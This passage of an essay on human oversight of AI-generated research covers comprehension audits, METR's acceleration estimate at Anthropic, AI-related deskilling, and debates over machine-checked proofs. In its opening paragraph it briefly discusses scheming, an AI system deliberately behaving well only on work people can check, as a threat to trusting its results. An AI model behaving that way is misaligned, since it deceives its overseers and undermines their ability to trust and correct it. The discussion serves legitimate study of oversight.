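For an AI system, evidence about the process includes how it behaves on work that people can check. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This inference fails if the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check, so Carlsmith puts great weight on detecting scheming.

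Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. People have a worse record on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy, which they can judge only by thinking them through. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to check the rest.

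Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that success at level 2 can't show what happens at level 3 unless someone understands how AI systems generalise. But they also suggest that researchers could choose tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, have novices judge them using a proposed method, and compare their verdicts with the experts'. Success would not prove that the method works beyond the experts' abilities, but a method that failed this test would deserve little trust on tasks that experts can't judge.

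### Testing whether the researchers understand

The people who approve AI-made research are part of the process that produces it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that by mid-2026, human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. The rate fell almost as much for changes with no detectable AI involvement, so AI may not be the only cause.

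The proposed audit works like a doctoral thesis defense. Independent experts choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They then call in the team responsible at short notice and question them for up to 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one team member must show they understood it when they approved the work. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

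Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

By one estimate, a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving auditors access. At about 45 auditor hours each, 90 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for roughly a year. A leading AI company could easily afford this. Finding auditors would be harder, because they need the same expertise as the researchers and must not depend on the company's goodwill.

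The audits would also miss a lot, because they check the reviewers more than the research. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team could pass by clearly explaining an experiment that measures the wrong thing. Ten teams could all pass while relying on the same false theory. Teams also wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do this fully.

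Nobody has yet piloted this test of how well staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a pilot found no gaps, the result could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the test was too easy. Planting a few projects whose teams had deliberately skipped the reading would help to show which explanation was right.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Auditors inside a company can examine secret material that readers of their report can't see. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 staff members and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

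METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, while other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because publishing the evidence might worsen the danger METR was assessing. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

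A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to supply the material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

An earlier case shows how much secrecy can hide. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company's best estimate was just below 2 and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July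 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version had little reason to suspect.

Readers who can't see the evidence can still judge METR's process, in Carlsmith's sense. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

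These are good reasons to take METR's estimate seriously, but they are the kind Hardwig's layman has for believing an expert. If METR misread the evidence, readers who trust it will make the same mistake. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without publishing any secrets, but both evaluators would still depend on Anthropic for complete and accurate data.

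## Whether AI shortens training or erodes expertise

Evaluators, auditors and referees need years of training before they can judge frontier research. AI could shorten that training by teaching people faster, or weaken it by doing the work they would have learned from. Researchers have only begun to measure either effect, so it is unclear how many people will be able to check frontier research.

### How AI could make experts broader

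In Jones's model, education costs (bD)^ε, where b is a person's breadth of expertise and D is the depth of knowledge. If AI tutors let people learn a times as fast, the cost becomes

E = (bD ÷ a)^ε

If AI lets people learn *a* times as fast, the same years of study make them *a* times as broad. In the earlier example, breadth fell to 0.7 of its original level. If AI also let people learn 40% faster, breadth would be 0.98 of its original level, almost no loss. With broader experts, the panels needed to check wide-ranging results would also be smaller.

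Summaries and translation between fields could help in a similar way. An algebraist might ask an AI system to restate a topology paper in algebraic terms instead of spending a year learning topology. But an algebraist who can't tell when the translation is wrong is trusting the AI system, and still can't check work in topology.

There is some evidence that well-designed AI tutors work. In a study reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a purpose-built AI tutor learned more than people who used an ordinary AI assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations, so the average person with the tutor did better than about 71% of those with the assistant. The sample was small, and the true advantage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.05 standard deviations. The study measured learning immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how much people remembered later.

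Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites evidence that this raised their ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. If research is similar, AI will help many people reach a good standard sooner but do less for the few who can judge the hardest results.

### The missing junior loop and the codifier's curse

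The opposing argument is that people learn to judge work by doing it. The economist David Autor puts the question to students in *LAIbor Economics* (2026), a set of lecture slides, asking whether people can gain judgement without the "grunt work" that AI increasingly does. Catalini and colleagues call the danger the "missing junior loop". Employers give AI the simple tasks that juniors used to do, and fewer juniors become experts. In their model, a person's experience, S, changes at the rate

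δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σT_sim)^(1−γ) − dS

Here T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time spent on routine work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. σ, between 0 and 1, is how good the simulation is compared with real work, and γ is how much theory matters compared with practice. δ is how fast people gain experience, and d is how fast it fades.

Suppose a trainee studies for four hours a day and does routine work for another four, and γ is 0.5. If AI leaves only one hour of routine work, the trainee gains experience half as fast. If γ were 0.9, the trainee would gain it only 13% more slowly. Simulated practice could replace the lost work, but if it is half as good (σ = 0.5), making up for three lost hours would take six hours of simulation. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that practising with AI could compress years of experience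 into months, but this is a prediction that nobody has yet demonstrated for research.

The argument assumes that employers take the routine work away from juniors and that simulations are too poor or too rare to replace it. The formula also leaves out anything people learn by checking, although referees surely learn something from refereeing. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics as an example of a subject with a high γ. Theorists may be less safe than this suggests, because they practise by solving problems, and AI now solves many of the problems that supervisors would once have given to students.

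In business, the first assumption looks plausible. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed (summarised by Lichtinger in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*). Adopters may have differed from other firms in other ways, and few of these jobs were in research. Universities also take on doctoral students partly to train them, and most firms lack that reason to keep juniors.

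The "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. When a specialist corrects an AI system's proof, the correction can become training data for the next system, reducing the need for the specialist. Refusing to help achieves little if another expert will sell the same knowledge. The curse depends on companies recording the corrections, models being able to learn the skill from them, and many experts knowing the same things. The last assumption is doubtful at the frontier of research, where only a handful of people may be able to judge a result.

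The curse could even benefit science as a whole, because an AI system that learned to check research as well as the specialist would add to checking capacity. The curse would do harm if the system also learned the specialist's blind spots, or if students decided it was not worth training for ten years in a skill that AI might soon copy.

### What people can do without the AI

Studies of AI and learning are useful here only if they measure what people can do once they no longer have AI. Comparing students' coursework with their exams isn't enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams that did not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap might have had little to do with AI.

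Randomised trials avoid this problem. Yao describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which access to ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school students' grades on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. This is worrying for checking, since a referee may have to spend days on one obscure page. But the tasks were short, and people training to be mathematicians are probably more persistent than most.

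The most relevant trial for software is Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. With so few people, the true gap could be anything from about 1 to 7 points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

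How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
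| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the people who handed the checking over to AI learned least.

A longer trial suggests that experience matters too. Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months. According to the newsletter The Signal, senior lawyers who had used it beat those who had not by 0.45 standard deviations on a later task without AI. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. One of the tasks listed in the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, is criticising existing drafts, which is closer to refereeing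 than writing code is. If the same holds in research, AI may make today's experts better at checking work but keep some of their students from becoming experts.

Frontier research depends on a small number of very able people, who may not learn like the average person. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. The study found no clear effect among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that these contests select people who use AI to help them practise, because those who let it solve practice problems for them don't qualify. This is plausible, but Yao could not observe AI use directly, and a programmer who is getting better will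 also solve more problems at the first attempt.

Experts might also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that points out growths, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

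A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI but kept no significant gain afterwards. The results don't rule out a drop among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. Both studies are little guide to how quickly a mathematician's judgement would fade, because endoscopists look for the same few things every day, while a referee meets a new argument in each paper.

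None of these studies tested whether people could find a mistake in frontier research, and none followed a student through a doctorate. They do suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it replaces the learner's own effort. AI tutors that make students do the work could therefore shorten training, but a student with a deadline has a strong incentive to ask for the answer instead.

### Fewer doctoral students in 2026, fewer checkers in 2036

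Fewer people are starting doctorates in the United States. The government statistics centre NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025. The total number of doctoral students was stable because earlier entrants were still enrolled. According to 周's *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (2026), a survey of 55 large research universities found that they had admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026.

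AI is probably not the main cause. 周 points to uncertain research funding and immigration policy, and the number of new foreign students fell by 16.2% in 2025, compared with 4.4% for Americans and permanent residents. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) quotes figures showing that domestic applications rose by 3% while international ones fell by 21%. Americans do not yet seem to be avoiding doctorates for fear that AI will make the degree useless.

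The effect on checking will take years to appear. Suppose that 100 people start training each year, become competent checkers after ten years and then work for 30. There are 3,000 checkers at any time. If entry falls by 15% in 2026 and stays there, the number of checkers doesn't change until 2036, when 85 new ones arrive instead of 100. If universities notice the shortage and restore entry that year, smaller groups will still keep arriving until 2045, leaving 150 too few checkers, or 5%. If they never restore it, the number of checkers will eventually fall to 2,550. AI tutors that cut training to eight years would give each person 32 working years and raise that number to 2,720.

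A 5% shortage is small compared with the growth in research that needs checking, since submissions to STOC doubled from one edition to the next. The larger risk is that the people who arrive in 2036 will have doctorates without having learned to judge research. Official counts would not show this, though they would show a fall in enrolment.

### Practice, hiring and pay

One response is to reserve some work for people. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Craftsmanship" laboratory, which uses AI as a tutor and accepts slower research in order to train scientists, and a "High Leverage" laboratory, which gives up some training and oversight to get more done. The Craftsmanship laboratory produces scientists who are better at checking AI research, but it may publish less, and its students then compete for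 jobs with students from the High Leverage laboratory.

Bans on AI are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. AI-writing detectors don't solve this problem. Ntampaka and colleagues cite a study in which the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Supervised tests are more promising, because students can practise however they like and then find out whether it worked.

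Hiring committees could apply the same principle. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by a group of theoretical computer scientists that committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the work at a board in a "chalk talk". The limit would remove the reward for producing dozens of papers with AI, and a chalk talk is harder to fake than a written statement about who did what. The limit is workable, because Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that many European employers and funding agencies already judge applicants on only a few papers.

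However, people who can explain their own paper may still be unable to find the mistake in someone else's. To find good checkers, a committee could also give each candidate an afternoon to look for an error planted in an unfamiliar paper. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), a doctoral student's appeal, asks committees to announce now what they will reward. That is sensible, since students are already deciding which skills to learn. But all this takes experts' time. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October called for new incentives and more support for early-career researchers, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts that many of the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty, whom journals also ask to referee.

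Universities and funders could also pay people to check research. At the pace of First Proof's referees, ten full-time checkers with the right expertise could read a release like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in about six months. A salary would give students a reason to spend ten years learning to judge work that AI can produce. But people who only check might slowly lose the skills that come from doing research, so paying many researchers to check for a day or two a week would probably be better than creating a separate profession.

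## Whether a correct result must also be understood

People who check a proof by reading it usually learn why the theorem is true. A computer can now check a proof without anyone learning why, so mathematicians have begun to argue about what they lose if they know a result is correct but nobody understands it. Hardly anyone denies that understanding is valuable, but people disagree about how much a result is worth without it, which depends on what they want the result for.

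### A tool, a source of ideas and a guarantee

People can use some theorems without understanding why they are true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a quick way to tell whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to work only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. In Eric Bach's later version, a computer runs a simple test on the number n up to 2(ln n)² times, where ln is the natural logarithm. A computer can easily run the roughly 106,000 tests this requires for a 100-digit number. Michael Rubinstein's page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports machine checks of the generalised version as well as the original, so Miller's method no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Programmers have other good ways to test primes, but many theorems in number theory assume the same hypothesis, and people can now use them all without knowing why it holds.

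So far, the Riemann proof is worth much less as a source of ideas. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would provide methods for other problems. The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui calls what is missing an "understanding debt" in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). The proof uses long chains of "theta lifts", a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Fukui argues that until someone understands why chains of a certain length work, nobody can apply the idea to the next problem, because only minds can transfer methods. That is too strong, since an AI system could reuse the method without explaining it, but people would then depend on the system to find each new use.

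A safety guarantee is different again, because people have to apply it as circumstances change. In the earlier example, a gap of 15 centimetres was provably safe for a robot arm whose brakes slowed it by 5 metres per second squared. Suppose a factory fits a heavier tool that reduces the braking to 4. The proof no longer applies, but the arm is still safe, because at 1 metre a second it stops in 1² ÷ (2 × 4) metres, or 12.5 centimetres. An engineer who knows the formula can work this out in seconds, but one who has only the certificate must switch the arm off or get a new proof.

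If an AI system can supply the new proof in minutes, there is little harm in not understanding the old one. It is much more dangerous not to know the proof's assumptions, because an engineer who doesn't realise that the guarantee depends on the brakes won't ask for a new proof. People may therefore not need to understand the proof, but they do need to understand the assumptions behind a guarantee and notice when they stop being true.

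### The case that understanding is the product

The topologist William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the opposing view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The mathematician David Bessis quotes it at the start of *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). According to Fukui's summary, Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand, and that formal checking is not the main reason mathematics is reliable.

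Bessis distinguishes "official math", the formal system of axioms and theorems, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that people use to expand it. One of Bessis's own favourite theorems took only a few pages to prove once the definitions were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later used those concepts in a 700-page book. Yet Bessis complains that, under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. If Bessis is right, AI is automating the proof of theorems, which mathematicians reward most even though finding the right concepts can matter more.

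In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar argument in a declaration that Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now produce such solutions without gaining new insight. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will ruin problems that would have led people to new ideas, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

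Jordan Ellenberg had taken a stricter view a year before the Riemann proof appeared. According to Cutts, he told the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof, adding "I just don't care that that exists". This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", like the one over the four-colour theorem. The 17 million lines are excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true, whatever people call them. Ellenberg is free not to care about that, but it matters to anyone who relies on a theorem that assumes the hypothesis.

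Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, explains that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that end, while others, Gowers included, lean towards solving problems, with understanding as the means. Neither attitude is wrong. Gowers also gives an example of what the medallists fear losing. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers discovered that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, equal to 1 × 2 × … × n. The attempt didn't prove the theorem, but it taught Gowers something that a certificate for the theorem would not have, and it made later lessons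 on polynomials much easier to understand.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters but finds the declaration naive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Doğan argues that universities and journals have rewarded the production of papers for decades, so it would be strange for them to blame machines for becoming very good at it.

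### Tao's account of digestion

Panidapu, who heard Tao speak at Stanford in May, reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Digestion means turning a proof into something people understand and can use. Generation and verification suit AI because they have the clear objective of finding out whether the theorem is true. Tao described digestion as "subjective and human-paced".

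Mathematicians used to do much of the work of making their proofs understandable while writing them up. They connected the work to earlier papers, pointed out which tools were new and commented on which techniques worked well. An AI system may give a deep inequality no more space than a routine simplification, so readers can't tell which parts to learn from. Tao imagined a case where a problem's solution had been verified but no expert could give a talk on it or answer questions about it.

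Six months later this was close to happening. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least digested:

| Result | What people could read on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Fluids without friction can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down in finite time, with no outside force | A proof written for people |
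| Fluids with friction can do the same (the unforced Navier–Stokes problem) | A paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing up |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code |

All three came with Lean proofs, so they differed far more in how well people could follow them than in how well a computer could check them.

### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think "undigested" is too kind a word for an unreadable proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis concluded that formal proofs of computer programs could not replace the social process by which people come to believe a theorem. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to OpenAI's October release and conclude that an unreadable proof doesn't work as a proof at all. They object to machine-checked proofs on grounds of specification, regress and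 utility.

**Specification.** Euler claimed in 1750 that V − E + F = 2 for any solid with flat faces, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not said exactly which solids the formula covered, and mathematicians took another century to settle this. DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal definitions can hide similar exceptions, so a machine may correctly prove the wrong theorem.

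DeMillo and Lipton are right about the danger, but they also predict that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never be sound enough for a formal proof to succeed. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this. Fukui recounts how Kevin Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed a possible exception in an early Lean version of the hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign one. If that value had been 0, there would have been a zero in the wrong place and the formal statement would have been false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll then showed that the assigned value is about −0.98. The current statement excludes s = 1 anyway. This was the kind of critical discussion that DeMillo and Lipton value, and it concerned a short statement that people could read.

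DeMillo and Lipton say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI model that wrote it, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program is not enough to trust it, because the tools used to inspect and run it may be corrupt. They also warn that one undetected flaw in a shared library could undermine everything built on it.

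Nobody has to trust the AI model, because the kernel checks whatever it writes. The other worries are legitimate, but human mathematics has the same weakness. Fukui cites the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, who discovered that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. The error had gone unnoticed for years because people seldom check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. Formal proofs are also easier to recheck than the printed literature. If someone finds a bug in a kernel, people can fix it and run the stored proofs again. Rubinstein ran a shortened version of the Riemann proof through six kernels in five hours.

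Benjamin Friedman says on Proofs and Prompts that believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does believe such theorems, but does not claim to know that a result is true before studying it and being convinced. Friedman thinks mathematicians learn by anticipating and answering a sceptic's objections. Lean can replace the sceptic in testing a proof, but its certificate gives the reader no practice in answering objections.

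Friedman is right that most people who believe the Riemann proof are trusting others, much as Hardwig's layman does. But they are trusting a procedure that anyone with a suitable computer can repeat, which is better than trusting two anonymous referees. Friedman's standard would also leave mathematicians knowing very little, since hardly any of them have studied the whole classification of finite simple groups. The standard is a better guide for a person learning mathematics than for a community deciding what to believe.

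DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof would be, even if the definitions and the kernel were perfect. In their view, it conveys one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", while the value of a proof lies in techniques that other people can adapt. This is their best objection, and it is right about the ideas in the Riemann proof.

Still, knowing only that a theorem is true can be very useful. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so verified machine proofs add to their tools. DeMillo and Lipton point out that a theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. But nobody can rely on X until someone proves the hypothesis.

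A failed attempt to formalise a proof can also show where the argument breaks. Fukui wrote a 60-page attempted proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it very unlikely to be correct and suggested formalising it in Lean, where one step failed. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but the proof required that their values never be square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Anyone who wants to continue the work can now start from the one missing claim instead of reading all 60 pages.

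### How quickly people are explaining the 2026 proofs

A certificate does less harm to understanding if an explanation soon follows. The early evidence on the Riemann proof is encouraging, though every account so far has left something out:

| Date | What appeared | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | A written proof |
| 22 November | A 265-page guide by Rubinstein, written with three AI systems | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
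| 25 November | A Lean version of about 76,000 lines by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude | An explanation for people |
| 2 December | A short derivation by Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | Proof of one arithmetic bound |

At the reading speed Cutts assumed, 76,000 lines would take about 16 working days instead of 13 years. This comparison exaggerates the gain in understanding, because shorter code may be just as hard to follow. The illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. The gaps that Rubinstein and Holtz left both seem to be in the hard estimate. So within two weeks mathematicians had a good outline of the proof, but nobody had written out its hardest part for people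 to read. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

Other famous results have attracted help quickly. Lance Fortnow reported in October that researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

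AI can do some of the explaining. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which approximate answers are hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and found the proof impossible to read without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked an AI model to state clearly what one component did, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

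An AI's explanation can be wrong, and Lean's kernel can't check whether prose makes sense. Readers can test the explanation by using its idea to prove something new and checking that proof in Lean. If the idea works on a second problem, they have probably understood something real.

Most of OpenAI's October results will not draw a large audience. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) found "tremendous ideas" in the papers but called them "atrociously written". *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) has invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite them. Volunteers will probably choose the results they find most interesting, and rewriting somebody else's proof does little for a career. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit traditionally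 earned by solving open problems. That would give people a reason to understand and explain the less famous proofs, provided hiring committees also learned to distinguish good explanations from those that are merely fluent.
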